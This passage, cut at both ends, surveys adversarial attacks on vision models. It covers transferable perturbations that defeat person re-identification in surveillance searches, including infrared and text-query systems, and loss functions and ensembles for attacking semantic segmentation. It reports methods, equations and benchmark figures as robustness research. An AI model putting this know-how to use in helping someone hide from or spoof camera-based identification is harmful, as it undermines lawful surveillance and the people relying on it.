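These experiments also cast some doubt on Bai and colleagues' suspicion that attention modules help HACNN resist attacks. When Wang and colleagues trained the generator directly against HACNN, its rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 fell from 90.6% to 0.9%. When they trained it against AlignedReID instead, HACNN still fell to 14.8%, while PCB, a part-based model without attention, fell less, from 88.6% to 31.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that attention may even be harmful. Neither group compared the same network with and without attention, so it remains unclear whether attention helps or harms.

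A universal perturbation is simpler still, because the attacker needs no generator during the attack. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2019) built one called MUAP in *Beyond Universal Person Re-ID Attack*, adding a loss term to make it depend less on a particular network. In later tests at 8/255, MUAP was slightly weaker than the mis-ranking generator when only the architecture was new, and slightly stronger when the dataset was also new.

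### Rehearsing the transfer during training

The mis-ranking attack trains its generator against one model and tests transfer only afterwards. The Meta Transferable Generative Attack (MTGA) makes transfer part of the training. It uses the generator and discriminator from the mis-ranking attack and adds two pools. One contains three surrogate models (a ResNet-50, the part-based PCB and a vision transformer), all trained on DukeMTMC-reID, and the other contains images from three datasets.

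As in the self-metric attack, the loss rewards distance from the image's original embedding, so the training needs no identity labels. Each training round consists of five rehearsals, which go as follows:

1. Draw two different surrogates, A and B, and two batches of images from different datasets.
2. Attack A on the first batch, and use the loss to make a trial update of a copy of the generator.
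3. Let the updated copy attack B on the second batch, and record the loss.
4. After all five rehearsals, change the original generator in the direction that lowers the average of the losses from step 3.

The generator improves only when what it learns from one model and dataset also works on another. This is meta-learning, in which the training objective measures how well an update generalises.

Step 3 includes two further obstacles. In 80% of cases, the method erases a fifth of the perturbation in square blocks, so that the generator can't rely on damaging one part of the body. The method also alters B to imitate a model with different training data. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean $\mu$ from each feature and divide by a standard deviation $\sigma$, both recorded during training. Because these numbers reflect the training images, MTGA replaces them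 with a random blend:

$$\mu_{mix} = \lambda\,\mu_{B} + (1-\lambda)\,\mu_{1}, \qquad \sigma_{mix} = \lambda\,\sigma_{B} + (1-\lambda)\,\sigma_{1}.$$

Here $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ are B's own values, $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the values B would have recorded on the dataset of the first batch, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

In the hardest test, which combined all three gaps, the eight target models had unfamiliar architectures and were trained on Market-1501, while the queries came from VIPeR, a small older dataset. At 8/255, MTGA reduced mean mAP from 38.0 to 18.5, so the targets kept about half of their accuracy.

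MTGA's improvement over earlier attacks seems to come more from a wider choice of training material than from meta-learning. The share of mAP that MTGA destroys is 11.3 percentage points higher than for the best earlier attack, but that attack had only one surrogate and one dataset to learn from. With the same three surrogates and three datasets as MTGA, the mis-ranking attack comes within 7.6 points. A version of MTGA that uses the full pools without meta-learning leaves a mean mAP of 20.2, only 1.7 points above the full method. Training with meta-learning takes 11.2 hours, compared with 4.0 for a plain generator with one surrogate.

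For MTGA, a new dataset is a bigger obstacle than a new architecture. On a familiar dataset, it reduces the mean mAP of new architectures to 7.7. On Market-1501, which it did not train on, it reduces the mean only to 24.9 for the three architectures it trained against and 23.3 for the eight others. One likely reason is that all three surrogates learned from the same dataset. New architectures are the bigger obstacle for MetaAttack, an earlier universal attack that trains on several datasets but against one network. Its noise reduced the mAP of a familiar architecture on Market-1501 from 75.5 to 4.2, but only lowered the mean for new architectures on a familiar dataset from 65.0 to 49.0. That test left out MetaAttack's second component, a change of colours, so it understates the strength of the full attack.

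### Attacking the coat, the hair and the shoes separately

A generator can succeed against its surrogate models by damaging one conspicuous feature, such as coat colour, but this would have less effect on a target model that relies more on shoes or hair. Bian, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to damage all of these features at once in *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion*.

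The attack uses CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 400 million images with captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and places an image near its caption in a shared embedding space. Person images in re-ID datasets have no captions, so the first stage of the attack constructs them. Each caption is a fixed sentence with five blanks, for the person's top, lower clothing, hairstyle, shoes and whatever they are carrying. Five small networks each take CLIP's embedding of the image and fill one blank with a pseudo-word, a vector that functions as a word but doesn't correspond to a real one. Training continues until the completed sentence matches pictures of the right person better than pictures of other people, while CLIP stays frozen.

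In the second stage, the five small networks are frozen too and a generator learns to alter the images. Let $s_i$ be the pseudo-word for attribute $i$ in the original image, $s'_i$ the one for the altered image, and $s^n_i$ the least similar pseudo-word for that attribute in the batch. The loss for each attribute is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \max\bigl(0,\; \lVert s'_i - s^n_i \rVert_2 - \lVert s'_i - s_i \rVert_2 + \alpha\bigr),$$

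where $\alpha$ is a margin. For the woman in the red coat, this might push the description of her top towards a white T-shirt while her shoes move towards somebody else's boots. The generator minimises the sum over the five attributes plus a loss of the same form on the embeddings of an ordinary surrogate, a ResNet-50 trained on DukeMTMC-reID.

The hardest setting in this study tested the attack on new architectures and a new dataset, Market-1501. At 8/255, mean mAP fell from 76.7 to 21.2. Without any vision-language model, the same generator reduced it to 45.8. Adding CLIP's image embedding brought this down to 27.9, an embedding of the whole sentence to 25.9, and the separate attributes to 21.2. Treating the attributes separately helps, but most of the gain comes from having a second model to attack. For that second model, Bian and colleagues used CLIP-ReID, a version of CLIP already adapted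 to re-ID on DukeMTMC-reID, so a comparison with attacks that had a single ResNet-50 is somewhat unequal.

The table gives the mean mAP of the same eight targets under each attack, always at 8/255.

| Attack | Models attacked in training | New architecture | New architecture and dataset | All three gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.0 | 76.7 | 38.0 |
| Mis-ranking | One | 17.5 | 43.1 | 24.5 |
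| MUAP (universal) | One | 19.9 | 39.8 | 22.8 |
| Mis-ranking with MTGA's pools | Three | 9.6 | 31.4 | 21.4 |
| MTGA without meta-learning | Three | 9.4 | 27.6 | 20.2 |
| MTGA | Three | 7.7 | 23.3 | 18.5 |
| Attribute-aware prompt attack | One, plus CLIP-ReID | 6.9 | 21.2 | Not tested |

One group at Hunan University developed the last two attacks and retrained the older ones for comparison. This makes the rows easy to compare, but another laboratory still needs to confirm the ranking. Attacks with the same budget can also differ in visibility. On a standard measure of similarity to the original image, where 1 means identical, MTGA scores 0.935 and the mis-ranking attack 0.951.

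### Infrared cameras

Many surveillance cameras switch to infrared at night, so a system may have to match a colour photograph taken by day with a grey image taken in the dark. An attack that alters colours has little colour to alter in the infrared image, and a perturbation computed for one type of image may have no effect on the other. Two papers at NeurIPS 2024 addressed this problem, and each describes itself as the first to examine the security of such systems.

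Gong, Zhong and colleagues, in *Cross-Modality Perturbation Synergy Attack for Person Re-identification*, compute one universal perturbation for both colour and infrared images, with a budget of 8/255. The algorithm adds the perturbation to a batch of colour images and takes a gradient step that moves their embeddings away from the average infrared embedding of the same person and towards that of someone else. It then adds the updated perturbation to infrared images and does the same with the two types swapped. Each step keeps momentum from the one before, which prevents the perturbation from working on only one type. The method also turns random images grey during training, since grey images lie between the two types. They report that the perturbation transfers to other visible-infrared models.

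*Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks and Ranking Disruption for Visible-Infrared Person Re-identification*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues, reports much larger drops in accuracy. On SYSU-MM01, a standard visible-infrared dataset, the attack cut the rank-1 accuracy of AGW, a common model, from 47.5% to 0.8%, and that of DEEN, a stronger model, from 74.7% to 1.7%. But the paper doesn't give a numerical limit on the size of the perturbation or describe a separate test in which the attacker has no access to the target model.

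The experiment may also measure more than the effect of changing the images. The method combines noise on the images with attention modules inside the re-ID network and a loss that drives the two types of image apart. The noise alone cut rank-1 from 46.7% to 16.7%, and the modules and the loss produced the rest of the drop. Yang and colleagues seem to have tested the altered network, in which case the near-zero scores partly reflect damage to the network. An outsider who can add noise to an image still can't insert modules into someone else's software.

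The attacks described so far are all digital. *Generative Adversarial Patches for Physical Attacks on Cross-Modal Pedestrian Re-Identification* (Su, Li and Gong, 2024) moved the attack on visible-infrared matching to physical patches.

### Searches by description, and changes in frequency

Some systems let an operator without a photograph type a description, such as "woman in a red coat", and receive a ranked list of images. *R^2TUA*, a 2026 CVPR conference paper by Wang, Lu and colleagues, presents an impersonation attack on this kind of search. Its generator alters an image of a person so that the system matches it to a false description. If the generator were given a picture of the woman and the words "man with a black backpack", the altered image would be meant to appear in searches for the man and not in searches for her.

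The attack keeps the perturbation small with a smooth function instead of ordinary clipping. Clipping has a gradient of zero wherever the perturbation exceeds its limit, so training can stall there, but the smooth function still passes a gradient back. Wang, Lu and colleagues report that the attack transfers to black-box models and does better than related attacks.

Sattar, Bukhari and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial AI through Frequency-Domain Imperceptible Attack on Person Re-Identification*, perturb images by altering the waves that compose them. Slow waves represent broad areas of brightness, and fast waves represent fine detail. The attacks compute the gradient of a triplet loss, convert the image and the gradient into waves, alter the waves and convert the result back into an image. One variant changes all the waves, one changes only their phases, and three change selected groups.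 In a white-box test on Market-1501, changing all the waves lowered a ResNet-50's rank-1 accuracy from 91.4% to 7.4%.

When they tried perturbations from a ResNet-50 on two other networks, the drop was smaller, and they call the black-box performance "comparatively limited". These tests changed only the network architecture. Their $\varepsilon$ applies to the waves, each of which covers much or all of the image, so it can't be compared with a limit of 8/255 per colour value. So far there is little reason to think that working with frequencies helps an attacker who doesn't have the weights.

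### From benchmarks to a deployed system

None of these studies attacks a deployed re-ID system. Wang and colleagues found no public re-ID service to test, so they used a Baidu service that detects people and lists attributes such as whether they carry a backpack. They added noise from their generator to web pictures of people with backpacks, and showed six for which the service no longer reported a backpack. The noise budgets were 20 to 40 brightness levels, up to five times the 8 levels in the table above, and they reported no success rate. The test shows that such noise can affect commercial software whose weights the attacker has never seen, but recognising a backpack is a classification task and doesn't involve searching a gallery.

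The target models in the benchmarks are also fairly old. Six of the eight in the table date from 2017 to 2019, and the newest is from 2023. The older networks generally lost more accuracy. When both the architecture and the dataset were new to the attack, MTGA cut the mAP of the 2017 model MuDeep from 49.9 to 6.2, while the two transformers, TransReID and PAT, still scored 37.9 and 40.5.

Two other models with high clean scores on Market-1501 lost very different amounts of accuracy under attack. The rank-1 accuracy of PASS, which learns partly from unlabelled images, fell from 96.3% to 16.4% under MTGA and 14.3% under the attribute-aware attack. CLIP-ReID fell from 95.5% to 53.7% and 40.8%, respectively. The 40.8% result is not a strict test of transfer, because the attacker had trained against another copy of CLIP-ReID.

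An attacker without access to the model can therefore expect to do serious damage on average but can't count on hiding a particular person. Under MTGA, the woman's altered picture still brings up a correct match in first place about half the time if the operator uses CLIP-ReID, and about one time in six if the operator uses PASS. The attacker doesn't know which model the operator uses and, without access to the search results, can't check whether the attack has worked.

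Image compression helps the operator only a little. JPEG compression raised one Market-1501 model's mAP under MTGA from 24.3 to 31.8. Access is a greater practical obstacle, because the attacks in the table alter a digital query, which few outsiders can reach. These attacks also aim only at evasion, so their scores don't measure how often an outsider could make the woman match a person they chose.

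## Why does the standard attack make segmentation models look safer than they are?

An attack can prove that a model is weak but not that it is robust. If PGD leaves 53% of the pixels correctly labeled, the worst-case accuracy within the same budget could be 53% or lower. PGD often stops far short of the worst case on segmentation models, because one perturbation has to change the predicted labels of 100,000 or more pixels, and the usual loss directs much of the attack at pixels that are already wrong.

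The standard attack carries PGD over from classification with a single change, which is to add up the cross-entropy of all the pixels:

$$L = \sum_a -\log p_a,$$

where $p_a$ is the probability that the model gives to the true class of pixel $a$.

### Ten steps in 2017

Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, ran what they believed to be the first rigorous test of adversarial attacks on modern segmentation models. They attacked eight architectures on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes, with budgets from 0.25 to 32 brightness levels. Their attacks included FGSM and an iterative version that pushes each pixel's prediction towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. The iterative attack took only ten steps at a budget of 8 levels.

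The most robust model was Deeplab v2, which processes the image at three scales. With perturbations of 8 levels, it kept 53.1% of its clean IoU under FGSM and 21.5% under the iterative attack. Size mattered less than expected, since E-Net, with 1.5 MB of weights, was often about as robust as a network with 341 times as many parameters. Arnab and colleagues suggested using such comparisons to choose models for safety-critical work.

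According to *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026), early studies of this kind led other researchers to the mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers. In their abstract, however, Arnab and colleagues use "inherent robustness" only to compare segmentation models with each other.

Arnab and colleagues' results suggest that the iterative attack was too weak. On Cityscapes, single-step FGSM did more damage at large budgets than the iterative attack, even though an attack with many steps can reach far more perturbations. They suspected that a property of the dataset was the cause. The iterative attack also had a harder goal, since it aimed at one particular wrong class per pixel, and it may have needed more steps.

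They did find another way a model can look safer than it is. Compressing the image as a JPEG or blurring it before segmentation seemed to protect Deeplab v2 well, but most of the protection disappeared when they averaged the attack's gradients over random versions of the same compression or blur, as in expectation over transformation. Transfer tests, which attack one model with perturbations computed for another, can also overstate robustness. FCN8 kept 84.9% of its clean IoU under iterative perturbations computed for single-scale Deeplab v2, but 15.2% under an attack that used FCN8's own weights.

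### Where the effort goes

To see what is wrong with summed cross-entropy, we can split the gradient that PGD follows into contributions from individual pixels. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x \sum_a L_a = \sum_a \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial L_a}{\partial u_{ak}}\, \nabla_x u_{ak},$$

where $u_{ak}$ is the logit of class $k$ at pixel $a$. The last factor describes how that logit responds to changes in the image, and it depends on the network alone. The choice of loss affects only $\partial L_a / \partial u_{ak}$, which sets how much each pixel counts.

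For cross-entropy, this derivative is $p_k$ for every wrong class and $p_y - 1$ for the true class $y$. The squared length of the pixel's gradient is therefore

$$\lVert \nabla_u L_{CE} \rVert_2^2 = (1-p_y)^2 + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k^2.$$

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to $1-p_y$. Their squares have the smallest sum when all of them are equal, and the sum can't exceed $1-p_y$ because $p_k^2 \le p_k$. This gives the bounds that Croce and colleagues use to explain the problem:

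$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; \lVert \nabla_u L_{CE} \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p_y)^2 + (1-p_y).$$

Both bounds rise as $p_y$ falls, so the pixels that are most wrong have the largest gradients. We can tighten the upper bound a little, because a sum of squares of positive numbers is never larger than the square of their sum. The gradient's squared length is therefore at most $2(1-p_y)^2$, which puts its length between $1-p_y$ and about $1.4(1-p_y)$.

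At one pixel in the street-crossing image, the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and classifies the pixel correctly. At another, it gives the true class a probability of 0.01, so that pixel is already misclassified. Under cross-entropy, their gradients scale as 0.1 and 0.99, so the misclassified pixel counts about ten times as much as the one the attacker still has to flip.

PGD uses only the sign of the summed gradient for each colour value. Suppose that raising one colour value would move the first pixel towards an error and the second back towards the right label, changing their logits by equal amounts. The sum is $0.1 - 0.99 = -0.89$, so PGD lowers the value, which moves the first, correctly classified pixel further from an error.

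For the same reason, the loss is a poor measure of the attack's progress. Lowering the true class's probability at the second pixel from 0.01 to 0.000001 raises the total loss by 9.2 but changes no label. The loss rises by only 0.8 when the probability at the first pixel drops from 0.9 to 0.4, where another class can overtake the true one. An image classifier doesn't have this problem because it makes a single decision, and once that decision is wrong, the attack has succeeded even if the loss keeps growing.

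### Giving each pixel a different weight

The remedies change how much a pixel's cross-entropy gradient counts, depending on how wrong the pixel already is.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, divided the pixels into those the model still labels correctly, $P^T$, and those it labels wrongly, $P^F$. For an image with $N$ pixels, their loss at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda(t)}{N} \sum_{j \in P^T} L_j + \frac{\lambda(t)}{N} \sum_{k \in P^F} L_k, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}.$$

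In a 100-step attack, misclassified pixels have zero weight at the first step. At step 51, correctly classified pixels have a weight of 0.75 and misclassified ones have 0.25, and at the last step the two weights are almost equal.

Gu and colleagues found that ignoring misclassified pixels throughout the attack works badly, because later steps change the perturbation without regard to those pixels and some of them return to the right label. Giving them a small fixed weight has a similar problem. With their schedule, the attack flips as many pixels as it can early on and then keeps them misclassified. Two curved schedules worked about as well as the linear one, so the exact shape isn't important.

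The SegPGD paper also measures an attack's progress by the share of wrong pixels rather than by the loss. In an attack on an adversarially trained model, pixels that were already wrong contributed most of the loss. Their share of the loss was smaller under SegPGD than under PGD, and after the same number of steps SegPGD had caused the model to misclassify more pixels. The paper's theoretical argument is less convincing. It compares the first step of the two attacks and assumes that pixels the model got wrong without any attack will stay wrong. For the later steps, it mostly restates what the weights are meant to do.

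SegPGD gives the same weight to a correct pixel at 0.99 and to one about to flip. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replaced this sharp division with a smooth weight, the cosine between the vector of predicted probabilities $p$ and the vector $e_y$ that has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere:

$$w = \cos(p, e_y) = \frac{p_y}{\lVert p \rVert_2}.$$

If the remaining probability belongs to one other class, the weight is 0.99 for our correct pixel and 0.01 for the wrong one. Agnihotri and colleagues prove that a small change in the model's output can change the weight only slightly, which should keep the attack from changing abruptly as pixels cross the boundary. Their weight also suits tasks where no pixel is simply right or wrong, such as estimating how each point moves between two video frames.

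Croce and colleagues proposed two other losses. One, masked cross-entropy, counts a pixel's loss only while the model labels that pixel correctly. They acknowledge that flipped pixels may flip back, as Gu and colleagues warned. Masking can also make the total loss drop when a pixel flips, so a successful step looks like a failed one. Because their optimiser uses the loss to set its step size, they apply the mask only when computing the gradient.

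Their other loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

$$D_{JS}(p \,\Vert\, e_y) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(p \,\Vert\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(e_y \,\Vert\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + e_y).$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between two distributions. Cross-entropy grows without limit, but this quantity never exceeds $\log 2$, so no single pixel can dominate the total. The gradient in their proof equals the cross-entropy gradient times

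$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\, p_y \log \frac{1+p_y}{p_y},$$

which goes to zero as $p_y$ does. Confidently wrong pixels therefore drop out gradually, without a mask.

Matyasko and colleagues made the strength of this effect adjustable. TsallisPGD uses the Tsallis cross-entropy

$$L_q = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q},$$

where $q$ is a number that the attacker chooses. As $q$ approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At $q = 0$ it is simply $1-p_y$, the probability that the model gives to all the wrong classes together. Differentiating gives

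$$\frac{\partial L_q}{\partial p_y} = -p_y^{-q} = p_y^{\,1-q} \cdot \left(-\frac{1}{p_y}\right),$$

and $-1/p_y$ is the derivative of cross-entropy, so the weight is $p_y^{1-q}$. With $q = -1$ the weight is $p_y^2$. The gradients of our two pixels become $0.81 \times 0.1 \approx 0.08$ and $0.0001 \times 0.99 \approx 0.0001$. In the earlier example the sum is now positive, and PGD moves the colour value in the direction that helps to flip the correct pixel.

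The length of the Tsallis gradient scales as $p_y^{1-q}(1-p_y)$. The first factor shrinks for pixels that are clearly wrong and the second for pixels that are very securely right. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives $(1-q)/p_y = 1/(1-p_y)$, so the peak is at

$$p_y^{\star} = \frac{1-q}{2-q}.$$

The attack concentrates on pixels whose true-class probability is near 1/3 for $q = 0.5$, near 2/3 for $q = -1$, and near 0.8 for $q = -3$.

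The table shows all of these weights applied to the two pixels. Its gradient sizes leave out a constant factor that is the same for both pixels.

| Loss | Weight at 0.9 (right) | Weight at 0.01 (wrong) | Gradient, right pixel | Gradient, wrong pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| SegPGD, first step | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| SegPGD, last step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
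| CosPGD, weights held fixed | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Tsallis, $q=-1$ | 0.81 | 0.0001 | 0.08 | 0.0001 |

Jensen-Shannon is the mildest of the new losses, since the wrong pixel still counts about two thirds as much as the right one. Croce and colleagues found that masking worked best for large perturbations and Jensen-Shannon for small ones. They conjecture that a large perturbation pushes wrong pixels so far past the decision boundary that they seldom return, so the attack can safely ignore them. A small perturbation, they suggest, leaves many pixels close to the boundary, so the attack has to keep giving weight to those it has flipped to stop them from flipping back.

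The tests with a fixed $q$ support this. On adversarially trained models for PASCAL VOC and ADE20K, the value of $q$ that gave the lowest pixel accuracy was 0.5 at 4/255, 0 at 8/255 and −1 at 12/255. At larger budgets, the attack worked best with a lower $q$, which focuses it more on pixels that are still classified correctly. The pattern did not hold on Cityscapes, where the best value was −2 at the smallest budget and −1 at the two larger ones.

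No single $q$ was best everywhere, so Matyasko and colleagues change it during the attack. They tried six schedules on validation images and chose one that increases $q$ linearly from $-2$ to $1$. The attack first focuses on pixels with a probability near 0.75 and gradually shifts to ordinary cross-entropy, much as SegPGD does.

### An ensemble that also attacks mIoU

Even with a good loss, the optimisation can get stuck. Croce and colleagues found that this sometimes happened with every loss they tried, even though a larger budget eventually brought accuracy down to zero. The gradients were evidently still informative, so they let the attack start outside its budget. Of 300 steps, the first 90 use a radius of $2\varepsilon$, the next 90 use $1.5\varepsilon$ and the last 120 use $\varepsilon$, so the final image stays within the real budget. At each change, the attack projects the perturbation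 into the smaller radius and continues from there. In nearly every test, this did more damage than 300 steps at a constant radius or three restarts of 100 steps each.

Their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs three attacks in this way with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One attack uses masked cross-entropy, another uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the third uses a loss aimed at mIoU.

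Attacking mIoU directly is difficult because evaluators compute it over the whole test set. The damage from one altered image depends on what happens in all the others. But false positives can only lower a class's IoU, so leaving them out of the denominator gives an upper bound, the share of the class's own pixels that the model gets right:

$$\text{IoU}_s \le \frac{TP_s}{N_s},$$

where $N_s$ is the number of pixels that really belong to class $s$. Averaging over the $K$ classes and separating the images gives

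$$\text{mIoU} \le \frac{1}{K} \sum_i \sum_s \frac{TP_{si}}{N_s},$$

with $TP_{si}$ counting the correct pixels of class $s$ in image $i$. This bound is a sum over images, so the attacker can reduce each image's share separately. Each correct pixel simply has a weight of $1/N_s$. SEA therefore divides the masked cross-entropy of every pixel by the size of its class, which it takes from the training images to avoid using the test labels for this.

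In the earlier image with 96 road pixels and 4 person pixels, each person pixel now counts 24 times as much as a road pixel. Misclassifying the four person pixels as road lowers the bound from 1 to 0.5, just above the actual mIoU of 0.48.

SEA then has to combine its three runs. For pixel accuracy, it takes whichever attack did the most damage to each image. For mIoU, the choices interact, and a test set of 1,449 images allows $3^{1449}$ combinations. The ensemble uses a greedy search instead:

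1. Start with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU on the whole test set, and use it for every image.
2. Shuffle the images. For each one, check whether switching to another attack would lower the overall mIoU, and switch if it does.
3. Repeat step 2 until a full round brings no improvement.

This usually takes five to ten rounds and almost no extra computing time. It finds a local optimum, so an even worse combination may exist.

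On an adversarially trained PASCAL VOC model at 12/255, masked cross-entropy alone left 31.5% pixel accuracy and an mIoU of 10.3. The class-balanced version left a higher pixel accuracy, 36.9%, but a lower mIoU, 6.7. SEA left the lowest values of both, 28.1% and 5.5. Its results hardly varied between random starts, and raising the number of steps from 300 to 500 gained only about 0.1 points.

Every attack in SEA still needs useful gradients, so Croce and colleagues warn that SEA can overestimate the robustness of a model whose defence hides them.

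### How much the loss matters

Matyasko and colleagues compared six losses in 21 settings (seven models at three budgets each). Every attack used APGD with 300 steps, one random start and the shrinking radius, so only the loss differed. The table gives the remaining pixel accuracy, in per cent, for seven of the settings.

| Model and budget | No attack | Cross-entropy | SegPGD | CosPGD | Jensen-Shannon | Masked | TsallisPGD |
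|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, undefended, 0.25/255 | 95.3 | 22.1 | 14.1 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| PASCAL VOC, undefended, 1/255 | 91.9 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cityscapes, adversarially trained, 1/255 | 94.9 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| PASCAL VOC, adversarially trained, 4/255 | 92.7 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 88.7 |
| Same model, 8/255 | 92.7 | 77.2 | 73.0 | 73.1 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 72.8 |
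| Same model, 12/255 | 92.7 | 53.1 | 35.9 | 34.6 | 38.4 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| ADE20K, adversarially trained, 12/255 | 70.5 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

At 12/255, someone who tested the PASCAL VOC model with cross-entropy would conclude that more than half of its pixels stay correctly classified in the worst case, but TsallisPGD reduces that share to 30.7%. At 4/255, all six attacks give nearly the same result because none of them can flip many pixels. The choice of loss matters most when many pixels can flip but the attack has to find a perturbation that flips them together.

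A perturbation budget of 1/255, a single brightness level, was enough to make the undefended PASCAL VOC model misclassify almost every pixel. Ordinary image files store only whole brightness levels, so they can't hold the perturbations allowed by the smaller budgets. Those rows therefore measure the network's sensitivity more than its vulnerability to a realistic attack.

TsallisPGD had the best average rank, at 1.38 for pixel accuracy and 1.57 for mIoU. Masked cross-entropy was second for accuracy at 2.43, and CosPGD was second for mIoU at 2.57, while plain cross-entropy was almost always last. These ranks overstate the advantage of TsallisPGD, the newest attack, because most of the improvement comes from abandoning plain cross-entropy and the remaining differences are often below one point. The comparison also leaves out the class-balanced loss from SEA. In tests by Croce and colleagues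 on what appears to be the same PASCAL VOC model at 12/255, that loss left an mIoU of 6.7, compared with 9.7 for TsallisPGD. The complete SEA did better than TsallisPGD on both measures, though with three times as many steps.

Comparing the two studies also shows that part of SEA's original lead over its rivals came from the optimiser. Croce and colleagues ran their own losses with APGD and the shrinking radius but used ordinary PGD for SegPGD and CosPGD. On the PASCAL VOC model at 12/255, SegPGD left 45.3% of pixels correct and CosPGD left 56.6%. With the better optimiser, Matyasko and colleagues got 35.9% and 34.6%, while their figures for Jensen-Shannon and masked cross-entropy were within 0.2 points of the earlier ones. CosPGD may also have done worse in the earlier test because Croce and colleagues computed its weights with a sigmoid function, whereas Agnihotri and colleagues specify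 softmax.

### How large must the perturbation be?

All of these attacks fix a perturbation budget and try to flip as many pixels as possible within it. ALMAProx, an attack by Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, instead fixes the share of pixels to flip, in practice 99% of the image, and looks for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ∞ norm that flips them.

The same result can look quite different under the two approaches. If the best attack within 8/255 cuts an image's pixel accuracy to 2%, the model has failed almost completely on that image, yet the image still counts as robust at 8/255 by the 99% criterion. The minimum perturbation is more useful for finding where a model breaks down completely, but partial damage doesn't count under the 99% criterion, even if the model misses every pedestrian.

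Croce and colleagues compared the methods by the 99% criterion on 160 PASCAL VOC images. On an undefended model, ALMAProx, masked cross-entropy and SEA performed about equally well. On an adversarially trained model, masked cross-entropy succeeded on every image within 32/255, whereas ALMAProx failed on 77% of them despite using 500 steps instead of 300. Croce and colleagues developed a competing attack and ran ALMAProx with its default settings, so tuning might narrow the gap.

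### Seventy-six models

The benchmark *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) covers a much wider range of networks. Its segmentation part includes 76 trained models, from the 2015 U-Net to recent transformers, on ADE20K, Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC. It runs PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD for 20 steps each and scores a model by its lowest mIoU.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, CosPGD drove nearly every model to an mIoU close to zero, which left no differences to analyse. A longer attack could only have lowered the scores further, so the finding holds even though CosPGD ran for only 20 steps and SEA improved substantially between 50 and 300.

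Under an ℓ2 budget, many models kept part of their accuracy. Models with better clean scores, including the larger versions of SegFormer and InternImage, generally kept more. Parameter count was a weaker predictor of how much accuracy a model kept.

The partial robustness is hard to interpret because the paper gives the ℓ2 budget as 64 without a unit. If the unit is one brightness level, the budget spread evenly over a 512 × 512 colour image changes each value by about 0.07 levels, less than a hundredth of what the ℓ∞ budget allows. If the unit is the full brightness range, the ℓ2 budget includes every perturbation that the ℓ∞ budget permits, so a well-optimised ℓ2 attack should have done at least as much damage as the ℓ∞ attack, but it did less. So either the perturbations were very small or the attack fell well short of the worst case.

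Mask2Former seemed to do better than the other architectures even under the ℓ∞ budget. It combines predictions for whole regions, and its implementation provides no separate loss for each pixel, so the benchmark could attack it only with plain PGD. In a further test on ADE20K, with a smaller budget of 2/255 but 40 steps, Mask2Former's mIoU fell to 0.35%, compared with 3.8% for a small SegFormer. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* concludes in its appendix that Mask2Former is "merely harder to attack", although its main text cites the model's higher robustness as evidence that design matters more than size.

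## What false scenes can an attacker make a segmentation model see?

In the previous section, any mislabeled pixel counted as a success, whichever class the model gave it. An attacker can also choose which false labels the model produces. In the street-crossing frame, they might want the model to label the woman in the red coat as road and leave the labels for the cars and buildings unchanged. An attacker who has the model's weights and can alter each image separately can do this almost perfectly. It is harder when one perturbation has to work on many images, when the attacker can alter only part of the frame, or when the model is unfamiliar.

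### From a target map to a perturbation

A targeted attack on a segmentation model takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the unaltered image and keep its class map. The attacker doesn't need the true labels.
2. Edit this into a target map $t$. To erase the woman, give each of her pixels the label of the nearest pixel outside her outline.
3. Split the pixels into a set $C$ to change and a set $P$ to preserve.
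4. Use PGD to step down the loss

$$L = \omega \sum_{a \in C} -\log p_a(t_a) + (1-\omega) \sum_{a \in P} -\log p_a(t_a),$$

where $p_a(t_a)$ is the probability that the model gives to the target class at pixel $a$, and $\omega$ sets the importance of the false part relative to the rest.

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) presented one of the first attacks of this kind, which did not try to preserve any of the correct labels. It randomly reassigns the classes in each image, so the target for all dog pixels might be train. The method, dense adversary generation, lowers the logit of the true class and raises that of the assigned class at every pixel the model still labels correctly. Each step changes a colour value by at most half a brightness level, and the attack runs for up to 200 steps. A pixel drops out of the loss as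 soon as the model mislabels it, even if the new label isn't the assigned one, so the attacker has only loose control over the final map.

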